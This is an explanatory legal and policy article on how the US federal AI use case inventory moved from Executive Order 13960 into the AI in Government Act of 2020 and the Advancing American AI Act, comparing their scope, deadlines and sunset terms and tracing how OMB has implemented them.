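# How Congress put the US federal AI use case inventory into law: the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act

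## What was the AI use case inventory before Congress wrote it into law?

An AI use case inventory is a government agency's list of the tasks for which it uses, or plans to use, artificial intelligence (AI). Most civilian US federal agencies submit one each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on management and spending, and publish part of it. President Trump introduced this requirement on 3 December 2020 in Executive Order 13960 (EO 13960), on trustworthy AI in the federal government. Congress put it into statute two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 (the 2022 Act). An earlier law, the AI in Government Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act), covered guidance and agency plans.

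Each entry in the inventory describes a purpose for AI rather than a piece of software. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. For example, the Commerce Department listed counting seabirds and seals in drone photographs. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, listed matching job seekers with openings on its employment site. The Department of Homeland Security listed a backpack unit that field agents use to analyze camera and radar data for activity at the border.

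Such a list can serve both the public and other agencies, which can learn who has already worked on the same problem. According to the order, the continued adoption of AI in government depends on public trust. Openness about how they use AI is one of the principles the order requires agencies to follow.

### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal agencies and officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that an order has legal effect only if it is based on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress. A valid order has the force of law and does not lapse when the President who signed it leaves office. EO 13960 cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general as its authority, without naming a specific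 statute.

An order is much easier to undo than a statute. A President can normally revoke or change an earlier order by signing a new one, without delay and without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush made most federal contractors post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked it in 1993, President George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and President Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Only a later statute can change a statute, and it has to pass both houses of Congress and then either be signed by the President or survive a veto. Congress can also write the terms of an existing order into a statute, as it did with a series of orders on sanctions against Russia. A President who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute.

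Under a procedure that President Kennedy set in 1962, draft executive orders go first to OMB's Director, and OMB circulates them to the agencies with an interest in the subject. After the President signs an order, OMB tells agencies how to comply, usually in memoranda. GAO describes OMB as the primary agency for setting the government's AI policy and guidance.

### The steps and deadlines in section 5

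Section 5 of EO 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) sets a series of deadlines for the inventory, most of which run from the completion of an earlier step. The last column below gives the latest date for each step in the first round, counting from 3 December 2020 and assuming each earlier step finished exactly on its deadline.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Latest date, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
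| Set and publish the criteria, format and mechanisms | Chief Information Officers Council | 60 days after the order | 1 February 2021 |
| Prepare the inventory | Each agency | 180 days after the Council finishes, then every year | 31 July 2021 |
| Share it with other agencies | Each agency | 60 days after completing it | 29 September 2021 |
| Publish it | Each agency | 120 days after completing it | 28 November 2021 |
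| Approve plans to fix or retire AI that is inconsistent with the order | Each agency | 120 days after completing the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Carry out those plans | Each agency | 180 days after approval | 27 May 2022 |

The agencies' 180 days did not start until the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' heads of information technology, had settled what an entry should contain. GAO dates the Council's guidance to October 2021, about eight months late, which pushed the deadline for the first inventories into spring 2022. The guidance called for at least five things about each use: information to identify it, a contact, a summary, its stage of development, and whether the agency could release it to the public. It also told agencies to submit their lists to OMB, which section 5 does not mention.

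Agencies had to list planned uses as well as current ones. They had to share and publish their inventories only as far as was practicable and consistent with law and policy on privacy, law enforcement, national security and other protected information. In the first round, the agencies themselves decided how these limits applied to each entry.

Section 5(c) also requires an agency, while compiling its inventory, to check the AI it already operates for anything inconsistent with the order, including the nine principles in section 3. Some of these principles are very general, such as respect for the nation's values. Others are specific enough for a reviewer to test. The benefits of a use should significantly outweigh its risks, and the agency should use the AI for the kind of task its developers trained it to do. Experts in the subject should be able to understand its results. The agency should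 also test it regularly and have a way to switch it off. If a system is inconsistent with the order, the agency must draw up a plan to either fix or retire it.

If agencies had done this thoroughly, the inventory would have been an audit as well as a catalogue, but the requirements are weak. The agency itself designates the official who approves the plans, and section 5 does not require it to publish them or submit them to OMB. The agency only has to "strive" to carry out the plans within 180 days, subject to its existing resources. The check also covers only AI already in operation, so an agency could list a planned use without anyone having reviewed it under section 5(c).

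### What the order left out

The order excludes the Department of Defense and any agency or component whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community. A department that does only some intelligence work is still covered. The order also excludes the independent regulatory agencies, which have some independence from the President and are listed at 44 U.S.C. 3502(5). They include the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore filed no inventory in the first round, though it also told GAO that it had no AI use cases to report.

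The remaining agencies had to list only their non-classified and non-sensitive uses, and the order does not define "sensitive". Section 9 takes out three further groups:

- AI in defense or national security systems, in whole or in part. An agency may itself determine that a system belongs here.
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation.
- AI research and development.

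The remaining scope is still broad. The order covers both standalone AI and AI within a larger system, whether the agency built it, bought it or had a contractor develop it, so long as it specifically serves the agency's mission, its decisions or some benefit to the public. It would therefore cover an AI component in a claims-processing system but not a writing assistant in an office word processor. The order uses a definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2019 defense authorization act as a "reference point". That definition is broad and rather loose, covering systems that learn from data, systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, and anything designed to think or act like a human.

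Under section 10(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone could enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. If an agency published no inventory, a journalist could write about it and a member of Congress could demand an explanation, but neither could sue the agency under the order. Pressure to comply had to come from inside the executive branch, or from Congress and its auditors.

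### The first inventories

Agencies responded to that pressure slowly. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that some agencies had complied with parts of the order through the summer of 2022, more than a year and a half after the President signed it.

The fullest evidence on this first round comes from GAO, which examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of 1,241 use cases, more than half of which came from NASA (390) and the Commerce Department (285). Almost half of the total were planned uses, and agencies described only about 200 as in current use. The public could see 888 of the entries. Agencies had marked the other 353 as not for release or had left the release question blank.

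Fifteen of the 20 agencies also submitted lists with gaps or errors, and 346 entries gave no stage of development. Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research and development projects, which the order excludes. The State Department later removed 15 entries that turned out not to be AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave one project's stage of development as "FDA approved", which was not among the choices. Its officials said that the choices did not fit their projects and that the form had no "other" option. Other agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions.

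The 1,241 figure is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the order covered. More than a fifth of the entries were research projects that should not have been listed, and a few were duplicates. The figure may also leave out some systems. GAO mainly compared the entries with the Council's instructions. This can reveal a blank field but will usually miss a system that an agency never listed. Still, there was no common list to check before the order, and GAO could now name 15 agencies and recommend that each correct its inventory.

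### Why a statute could matter

Better instructions could fix bad data, but they could not stop a President from revoking the order that required the inventory. No President did so. President Trump left office seven weeks after issuing EO 13960, his successor kept it, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the order, along with the 2022 Act and an OMB memorandum, as a source of the duty to report. But nobody could count on that in 2020 or 2022. A statute would prevent a President from ending the inventory alone for as long as the statute lasted. Whether it would also let outsiders go to court would depend on how Congress worded it.

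Small bills on government management seldom get a vote of their own, and both AI laws passed as parts of much larger acts. The 2020 Act passed in an omnibus, a single act that bundles many of the year's spending bills, and the 2022 Act passed in the annual defense authorization act. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such measures "hitchhikers" and found that more Senate bills become law inside House laws than on their own. Attaching a bill to a large act helps because the large act is likely to pass. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, treats the defense act as the stark exception to Congress's general failure to renew its authorizing laws on time. The defense act also attracts a wide range of provisions. Roll Call reported in *NDAA a magnet for far reaching amendments* (2022) that the House version of that year's bill included a rabies vaccine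 program for the pets of government employees abroad.

Laws that pass this way can be hard to find afterwards. The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject, but only Congress can add a section to some of its titles, including title 40 on public buildings and property. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *About Classification of Laws to the United States Code* explains that when a freestanding provision belongs in such a title, the editors print it as a note under an existing section. Both AI laws appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* as notes to section 11301 (cited as 40 U.S.C. 11301 note), which is a single sentence about the duties of OMB's Director. Such a note is as much the law as a numbered section, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and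 Features*. EO 13960 appears a few pages later under the same section, as an executive document, but being printed there does not protect it from revocation.

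## Did the AI in Government Act of 2020 create an inventory?

The AI in Government Act of 2020 did not create an inventory. The words "inventory" and "use case" do not appear in it, and nothing in it requires an agency to list the AI it uses. The Act set up an AI center at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. It required OMB to write guidance on AI for the whole government and each agency to publish a plan for following that guidance. It also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to define a category of federal jobs in AI. The provision closest to an inventory required the GSA center to publish information about agencies' AI projects, and that requirement ended in December 2025.

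### The AI Center of Excellence

Section 103, as printed in the U.S. Code, creates the AI Center of Excellence, a program at GSA. Its job was to bring together people from agencies, industry, universities and nonprofits to discuss developments in AI, and to advise agencies on buying and using it. It also advised OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI policy. Under section 103(b)(2), the Center had to collect information on "programs, pilots, and other initiatives led by other agencies" and publish it on a public website.

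This duty was much weaker than a requirement to produce an inventory. It applied only to the Center, and agencies had no obligation to send the Center anything. Section 103 did not require the published information to be complete, and it set no format or schedule. A web page describing a dozen promising pilots would arguably have been enough. EO 13960, by contrast, required each agency to produce an inventory every year.

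GSA created the Center in October 2019 in response to the pending legislation, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), the report that accompanied the Senate bill. Section 103 therefore gave an existing program a basis in statute, but only for five years, and that basis lapsed on 27 December 2025. GSA can still do some of the same work under a separate law, which Congress enacted on the day President Trump signed EO 13960. That law lets GSA help agencies adopt new technology, including AI, until December 2027.

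### OMB's memorandum and the agencies' plans

Section 104 gave OMB's Director 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to send a memorandum on AI to the head of every agency. A draft for public comment was due by 25 June 2021. The memorandum had to do the following:

- inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, including the responsibilities of the officials who manage it
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security
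- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects and unintended consequences, including policies for identifying the data that AI systems learn from and analyze
- provide a template for the agencies' plans

Each agency then has 180 days to submit a compliance plan to OMB and post it on its website. The plan explains how the agency will "achieve consistency with the memorandum". An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to may post a written statement to that effect instead. OMB must update the memorandum within two years and then every two years for ten years, and agencies must submit and post their plans again within 180 days of each update.

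A compliance plan covers rules and responsibilities rather than the particular uses that an inventory lists. An agency could name its responsible officials and promise to revise its policies without identifying a single AI system. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025), for example, presents the National Archives' strategy for encouraging AI and strengthening its governance. Agencies have to tell the public about their actual use of AI only in the alternative statement, which says they have none.

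The Act's plans cover more agencies than EO 13960 does. The Act uses the definition of "agency" in 44 U.S.C. 3502, which includes the independent regulatory agencies that the order left out. It also does not exempt the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

### Federal jobs in AI

Section 105 gave OPM 18 months, until late June 2022, to identify the skills that AI jobs need and to create or update an "occupational series", the government's classification for a type of job. OPM also had to estimate how many employees each agency had in AI-related positions, which is the only count the Act requires, and to forecast how many the agency would need in two and five years.

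OPM missed the deadline. It published a memorandum on AI skills in February 2024, but Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reported that OPM still had no AI job series and did not want a single one. Instead, OPM planned guidance covering several kinds of position. According to GAO, by May 2024 OPM had produced the estimate and the forecast but had not created a job series or updated an existing one.

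### How the bill changed in Congress

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1363, on 8 May 2019 with Senators Cory Gardner, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris. Representatives Jerry McNerney and Mark Meadows introduced a House version, H.R. 2575, the same day (Vote Smart, *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption*, 2019). Both bills had bipartisan sponsors.

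The original Senate bill came closer to an inventory than the final Act. According to a summary from Senator Schatz's office, agencies would have had to review their AI applications and identify the high-priority ones. They would then have written "governance plans", held public hearings on them and updated them every year. GSA would have run a single website with all the plans. But the bill did not require agencies to publish a list of the applications they had reviewed.

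In November 2019 the Senate committee replaced the whole text with a substitute from Senator Portman and Senator Gary Peters. The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) prints the original and the replacement together, which makes it possible to follow the main changes through to the final Act:

| Provision | Introduced, May 2019 | Reported by committee, June 2020 | Enacted, December 2020 |
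|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the AI Center | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Agencies review their own AI | Yes | No | No |
| Who writes a plan | Every agency | Agencies that use or expect to use AI | Every agency, unless it states that it has no AI and expects none |
| When agencies renew their plans | Every year | No requirement | After each update of OMB's memorandum |
| One website for all plans | Yes | No | No |
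| Deadline for the AI job series | 180 days | 1 year | 18 months |

The committee's report describes an online repository of all the agencies' plans, which GSA would create and maintain, but the bill text that the committee approved has no such provision. That description is probably left over from the original bill. Anyone who relied on the report would conclude that Congress dropped the repository late in 2020, but it was already gone when the committee reported the bill.

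Later changes weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. The final text halved the time the Center would exist and removed an annual briefing to Congress on its work. But it required agencies to write new plans after each update, and it required agencies without AI to say so in a statement, so that a missing plan could no longer be taken to mean that an agency had no AI.

### What members wanted from the plans

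On 14 September 2020, the House passed a version of H.R. 2575 almost identical to the final Act. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Representative Michael Cloud said the plans would give greater insight into agencies' AI activities and make agencies publicly accountable for how they used AI in their decisions. Representative Carolyn Maloney said agencies would use the plans to show OMB that they were following its guidelines, which is closer to what section 104 requires. The insight Cloud expected would need details of particular systems, which a plan does not have to include.

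McNerney told the House that the plans must address privacy and civil liberties. The Senate committee's version had listed privacy among the interests that OMB's memorandum should protect, but the text before the House did not. Section 104 does not mention privacy, so whether the plans had to address it depended on what OMB put in the memorandum.

Members had little official information on how much agencies were using AI. According to the Senate committee's report, over 120 agencies had some form of AI, a figure it attributed to an online video by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues. Representative Cloud cited a 2018 IBM survey in which nearly half of the responding agencies had adopted AI. An inventory would have supplied better figures, but nobody in the House debate proposed one.

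The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate committee's version of the bill would cost only around $2 million a year. About $1 million would go to running a website, and most of the rest to four or five new employees at the Center. The final Act reduced the need for new staff by requiring GSA to use existing employees and people on loan from other agencies as far as practicable.

### Why the Act did not codify EO 13960

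Nearly all of the 2020 Act's text predates EO 13960, so Congress could not have been putting the order into statute when it wrote that text. The House passed the Act 80 days before President Trump signed the order, and the Act became law on 27 December 2020, 24 days after he signed it. Both documents use the definition of AI from the 2019 defense authorization act, but the Senate committee had already adopted that definition by June 2020.

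Congress did not add an inventory when it included the bill in the year-end spending act in December, and the enacted text does not mention the order.

Members had in mind an earlier executive order, with which President Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019 to promote research, training and technical standards. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that the bill would codify and expand federal work connected with that initiative, including GSA's new Center. In the House, Cloud praised the 2019 order but said it had not set the accountability rules agencies needed when they used AI. The bill was meant to fill that gap, part of which EO 13960 addressed separately.

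### A memorandum two and a half years late

OMB missed both of its 2021 deadlines. The Act has no penalty for lateness, so members of Congress could do little more than complain. In late 2022 Senator Portman, by then the senior Republican on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, wrote to OMB Director Shalanda Young, urging her to issue the guidance swiftly. In the letter, published in the committee's *Portman Presses OMB on Implementation of AI in Government Act*, he argued that agencies were already running AI systems and that the value of those systems was in doubt without OMB's guidance.

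OMB released a draft another year later, on 1 November 2023, and took comments until 5 December, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, about two and a half years after the statutory deadline. The memorandum did not include the required template for agencies' plans, and GAO noted in May 2024 that OMB had still not given agencies one.

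The delay also delayed the agencies' plans, because their 180 days did not start until OMB acted. The first plans would have been due in March 2022 if OMB had met its deadline, but they were due in September 2024 instead. By then, agencies had been compiling inventories under EO 13960 for more than two years, which is further evidence that the inventory did not depend on the 2020 Act.

OMB's delay in issuing the memorandum also prolonged the Act's effect, because the ten years of updates run from the first update's deadline, which depends on when the memorandum is issued. Had OMB issued it in September 2021, the updates would have ended in 2033. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) instead required compliance plans every two years until 2036. GAO counts from the memorandum that replaced M-24-10 in April 2025,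 so it expects the next update by 3 April 2027 and the last by April 2037.

### How the Act supports the inventory

The 2020 Act helps the inventory indirectly by giving OMB a standing duty to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21, both include instructions on the inventory, although section 104 does not require them to. M-24-10 also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order from President Trump then called for OMB to revise the memorandum. The Act still required a memorandum, so OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. OMB's new Director acknowledged this in a footnote to M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which states that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum" (Vought, 2025).

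The Act gives OMB limited explicit power. It requires OMB's memorandum to "inform" policies, "recommend" approaches and "identify" best practices. Agencies have a firmer obligation, because they must plan to become consistent with whatever OMB writes. A future OMB Director could remove the inventory from the memorandum and still comply with section 104.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* does not list the 2020 Act among the sources of the inventory duty. However, the 2022 Act linked the 2020 Act to EO 13960 for the first time by telling OMB to consider the order's principles when writing the guidance required by section 104 of the 2020 Act. This was possible only because OMB had still not written that guidance 15 months after its deadline.

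## What does the Advancing American AI Act require, and how does it differ from the executive order?

Section 7225 of the 2022 Act requires OMB's Director to make each agency keep an inventory of its AI use cases, share it with other agencies and publish what it can. The Act also has provisions on contracts, pilot projects and purchasing. It covers more agencies than EO 13960 and, read literally, more kinds of AI. But it leaves out the order's check for AI that conflicts with the order's principles, and it sets no date for publication. The inventory requirement lasts only about five years, while the order has no end date.

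### From S. 1353 to the defense act

Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, introduced the original bill, S. 1353, on 22 April 2021. The committee approved it with a substitute text on 12 May but did not formally report it to the Senate until 19 December 2022, in Senate Report 117-270, according to LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021). The bill died in the Senate, but a revised version of its text became law four days after that report, as part of the annual defense authorization act.

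A larger bill had already included a version of the Advancing American AI Act in 2021. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems Legal Update (2Q21)* (2021) describes provisions under the same title that required OMB to consider EO 13960 when writing its AI policies. Peters's original bill did not mention the order.

That original bill, which the U.S. Senate's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021) prints in full, was much stricter about the inventory. It would have directly required the heads of agencies to prepare an inventory every year for ten years. OMB would have had to tell them what to publish and in what format, and to make sure that a central public directory existed. Agencies would also have had to check their existing AI against OMB's guidance and fix or retire anything inconsistent with it, much as section 5(c) of the order requires. The bill did not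 exempt the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

The final Act gives little explanation of why Congress wanted an inventory. Section 7222 lists four purposes, which concern competitiveness, turning research into working applications, modernizing agencies in line with American values, and testing AI to make government more effective. None mentions telling the public what agencies use. Section 7225(b) comes closest to giving a reason. It describes a central directory meant to inform the public and companies that want to sell to the government, and to identify uses that several agencies share.

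The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave its general reasons for legislating on AI in its report on its work in 2021 and 2022, *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2023). It expected AI to help with tasks such as predicting the paths of storms, but noted experts' concern that improper use could harm Americans and compromise national security.

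### What section 7225 requires

Section 7225(a), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, does not address agencies directly. It gave OMB's Director 60 days from enactment, until 21 February 2023, to start requiring the head of each agency to:

- prepare and maintain an inventory of the agency's AI use cases, including current and planned uses
- share the inventory with other agencies
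- make the inventory available to the public, "in a manner determined by the Director"

The duty falls on the Director first, so an agency that had received no instructions from OMB could argue that it had not yet broken the law. The Director must consult the Chief Information Officers Council, the Chief Data Officers Council and any other interagency bodies the Director considers appropriate, but does not need their agreement.

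Agencies have to share and publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable" and in line with law and policy on protected information. Congress took this wording almost unchanged from the order. The reference to policy gives the executive branch some control over the limits, since it can change its own policies on protected information without action by Congress.

Under section 7225(b), the Director is only "encouraged" to have another body host a central online directory. Section 7225(c) allows agencies to coordinate their sharing through several interagency councils, including those for finance and purchasing officials. Section 7225(d) exempts the Defense Department from the inventory only. Section 7228 exempts the intelligence community from the whole Act.

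Section 7225 does not define "use case" or list what an entry must contain. It sets no date for publication and no penalty for an agency that publishes nothing. It also does not require a report to Congress, although other parts of the Act require OMB to brief congressional committees on AI contracts and pilot projects. If OMB asked for nothing more, an agency could arguably comply by publishing a list of one-line descriptions.

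The Act does not expressly give outsiders a right to sue, but it also lacks the order's clause denying them one. Someone who wanted to force an agency to publish its inventory would have to rely on general administrative law. The agency could answer that publication was not practicable, or that it had followed the Director's instructions.

### The Act and the order side by side

The Act does not repeal or amend the order. An agency that comes under both has to comply with both, and GAO included both in its 2025 review of agencies' current AI requirements. The main differences are as follows:

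| | EO 13960 | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | Federal agencies, except independent regulatory agencies, the Defense Department and bodies that do only intelligence work | Federal agencies, including independent regulatory agencies, but not the Defense Department or the intelligence community |
| Uses covered | Current and planned uses, except classified and sensitive uses, national security systems, research and development, and AI in common commercial products | Current and planned uses, with no exceptions in section 7225 for particular kinds of AI |
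| Who gives instructions | Chief Information Officers Council | OMB's Director |
| Frequency | Every year | Agencies must "maintain" the inventory; no set interval |
| Publication | Within 120 days of completing the inventory, as far as practicable | No deadline; as far as practicable, in the manner the Director chooses |
| Review of non-conforming AI | Agencies must look for it and plan to fix or retire it | No requirement |
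| Duration | No end date | Until December 2027 or February 2028 |
| Who can end it early | The President, by a new order | Congress, by a new statute |

The Act covers independent regulatory agencies because, like the 2020 Act, it uses the general definition of "agency" without the order's exception for them. These agencies must therefore keep an inventory once the Director tells them to, but the order does not require them to review their AI against its principles.

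The difference in which uses they cover is less certain. The order excludes classified and sensitive uses, while the Act requires an inventory of an agency's AI use cases in general and protects sensitive information only when the agency shares or publishes the list. Read literally, the Act means an agency should record a sensitive use even if nobody outside the agency ever sees the entry.

A later bill by Senator Peters, the U.S. Senate's *S 4495 Peters Substitute As Modified* from 2024, gives some evidence against that reading. It would have ended the order's exemption for classified and sensitive uses, which would have been less necessary if the 2022 Act had already required agencies to record them. But a bill that Congress did not pass is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and its drafters may have wanted only to remove doubt. The bill also expressly excluded independent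 regulatory agencies, which supports the view that a law covers them when it uses the general definition without an exception.

The Act sets no fixed interval, but this matters less for agencies under the order, which already have to prepare an inventory every year. For independent regulatory agencies, the annual cycle has to come from OMB's instructions. The word "maintain" suggests that agencies should keep the list current, but the Act does not say how soon they must add a new use or remove an old one.

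### Does the Act cover AI in ordinary office software?

Like the order, the Act excludes common commercial products such as word processors, but the exclusion is in the definition of "artificial intelligence system" in section 7223(4). Section 7225 does not use that term and instead requires an inventory of "artificial intelligence use cases".

The Act defines "artificial intelligence" separately, using the same definition as the 2020 Act, with no exclusion for commercial products. The term "artificial intelligence system" appears in other provisions, including those on contracts, on training for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, and on the risks of pilot projects. That term's exclusion therefore has a clear effect on those provisions, even if it has none on the inventory.

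On a literal reading, an employee who uses AI in a word processor to summarize a report is using AI for a specific task, and the agency should list that task. The argument against this reading is that Congress borrowed the exclusion from the order's rules on the same subject and probably did not expect every agency to list each writing aid and navigation app. Listing them all would also make the more important uses harder to find.

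The literal reading fits the text better because Congress copied the order's limits on sharing and publication into section 7225 and could have put the commercial exclusion there too. But that reading is impractical enough that the mismatch may well be a drafting mistake. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, OMB takes a middle course by asking agencies for consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI.

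### A hypothetical example: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Suppose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors, has three AI tools. Its employees use a writing assistant built into their word processor. Its researchers are testing a prototype that predicts cracks in reactor pipes, and inspectors expect to use it next year. Its enforcement staff use a tool that picks companies to investigate, and those companies could evade it if they knew how it worked.

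The order requires nothing from the Commission for any of the three uses, because the Commission is an independent regulatory agency. The table also shows how the order would treat the same uses at a department it covers, such as the Department of Energy.

| Use | Order, at the Commission | Order, at the Department of Energy | Act, at the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-processor assistant | Nothing | Nothing, because it is part of a common commercial product | List it on the literal reading; leave it out if the commercial exclusion applies |
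| Research prototype | Nothing | Nothing while it is research and development | List it as a planned use |
| Sensitive enforcement tool | Nothing | Nothing, because the use is sensitive | List it, but withhold protected information |

The Act column applies if the OMB Director has told the Commission to prepare an inventory and has not given narrower instructions about what to include.

The prototype belongs on the list because the Commission plans to use it for inspections. If the researchers were only studying a new method, with no plan to apply it, the Commission could reasonably argue that there was no "use" to record. Section 7225 has no exception for research, but it does not require a list of every AI experiment.

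The Commission would have to decide separately what to record, share and publish about the enforcement tool. It might give other agencies a full description and the public a general one, or withhold the entry from both. Section 7225 does not expressly require agencies to send their inventories to OMB, so an outside check on those decisions would depend on what its Director asked for.

### How the Act connects the order to the 2020 Act

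The 2022 Act mentions the order by name only in section 7224(a), which requires OMB's Director to consider the order's principles when developing the section 104 memorandum. The Director must also consider recommended practices from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and input from other agencies, academia, industry and experts on privacy and civil rights.

This means the order's principles could indirectly reach agencies that the order does not cover, such as independent regulatory agencies and the Defense Department, because those agencies' compliance plans would have to address any principle that OMB put in the memorandum. But the Director only has to "consider" the principles and can decide not to adopt them. Section 7224(a) also does not mention the order's inventory, so it does not put that part of the order into statute.

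The provision would probably still have some effect if a President revoked the order, because it refers to the order's principles, which OMB could still consider.

It is less clear whether the duty applies each time OMB updates its memorandum. Section 104(a) requires the original memorandum, and section 104(d) requires the updates. Peters's first version of the 2022 Act listed people whose views OMB had to consider "in developing updates", but the final version refers only to the guidance required by section 104(a). Read narrowly, this means the duty ended when OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, though a broader reading would treat an updated memorandum as still being the guidance that section 104(a) requires.

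OMB's memoranda treat the three texts as related but do not settle this question. Young cites section 104 of the 2020 Act together with sections 7224 and 7225 of the 2022 Act. In the replacement memorandum, M-25-21, OMB includes updating the inventory in a group of requirements that it describes as consistent with both Acts and EO 13960.

The 2022 Act also relies on the section 104 memorandum for its rules on contracts. Section 7224(d) gave OMB one year to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts followed the memorandum, protected privacy and civil rights, and dealt with data ownership and security. That deadline passed on 23 December 2023, three months before OMB issued the memorandum.

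### When does the inventory duty expire?

Under section 7225(a), the Director must impose the inventory requirement within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The section does not state when the five years begin. They end on 23 December 2027 if counted from enactment, or on 21 February 2028 if counted from the end of the 60 days.

The February date fits the wording better, because "thereafter" most naturally refers to the 60-day deadline just before it. Section 7226, which requires OMB to run four AI pilot projects, uses similar wording. OMB must brief Congress on the pilots within one year of enactment, and then "annually thereafter for 4 years". The section expires five years after enactment. If the four years start at the first briefing deadline, they end when the section expires, which suggests that the five years in section 7225 also start at that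 section's first deadline.

The main argument for December is that the provisions on AI contracts in section 7224(d) and on pilots in section 7226 both end five years after enactment, and Congress may have meant the inventory duty to end with them. But Congress stated that date explicitly in those two provisions and used different words in section 7225. Agencies that want to be sure of complying should therefore assume that the duty lasts until February 2028. Members of Congress who want to avoid a gap should renew it by December 2027.

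The five-year limit in section 7225 applies only to the Director's duty to require inventories. The subsections on the central directory, sharing and the Defense Department have no end date. Sections 7224(d) and 7226, by contrast, each have a sunset clause under which the whole provision "shall cease to be effective". Once the five-year limit passes, the other subsections of section 7225 would remain in the statute, but the Director would no longer have a duty under that section to require the inventories on which the directory and sharing depend.

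The Act also does not address what happens to instructions that OMB has already issued. They would not necessarily lapse when the Director's duty ends, since OMB also relies on the order and its own memoranda, but the Director could then withdraw them without violating section 7225. Agencies under EO 13960 would still have to prepare an inventory every year unless a President revoked the order. Neither the order nor section 7225 would require independent regulatory agencies to prepare one.

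## How have OMB and the agencies carried out the law?

OMB has required an inventory every year and has used the 2022 Act to extend the requirement to the independent regulatory agencies, which EO 13960 leaves out. It also lets agencies omit most research and report common office uses of AI as a group, although section 7225 provides for neither. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025. Compliance is uneven. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory only in March 2026, and most entries for the riskiest AI in operation lack some of the required information.

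### The authorities OMB cites

The Chief Information Officers Council updated its inventory instructions in 2023, but their title still mentioned only EO 13960, as GAO notes in a July 2025 report on generative AI. OMB invoked section 7225 in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, 13 months after the section's deadline for imposing the inventory requirement. Most agencies were already compiling inventories under EO 13960, so the delay mattered mainly for independent regulatory agencies.

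In M-24-10, Young told every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to inventory its AI use cases at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. This filled two gaps in section 7225, which sets no interval for the inventories and does not expressly require agencies to report to OMB. From 2024, agencies also had to identify the uses that affected people's rights or safety and explain how they managed the risks.

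Young cited both Acts and Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also relied on EO 14110. The authorities changed after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025:

| Document | Date | Authorities cited |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | 2020 Act, 2022 Act, EO 14110 |
| Instructions for the 2024 inventory | August 2024 | 2022 Act, EO 14110, M-24-10 |
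| M-25-21 | April 2025 | 2020 Act, 2022 Act, EO 13960, President Trump's January 2025 order on AI |
| Instructions for the 2025 inventory | June 2025, later revised | 2022 Act, EO 13960, M-25-21 |

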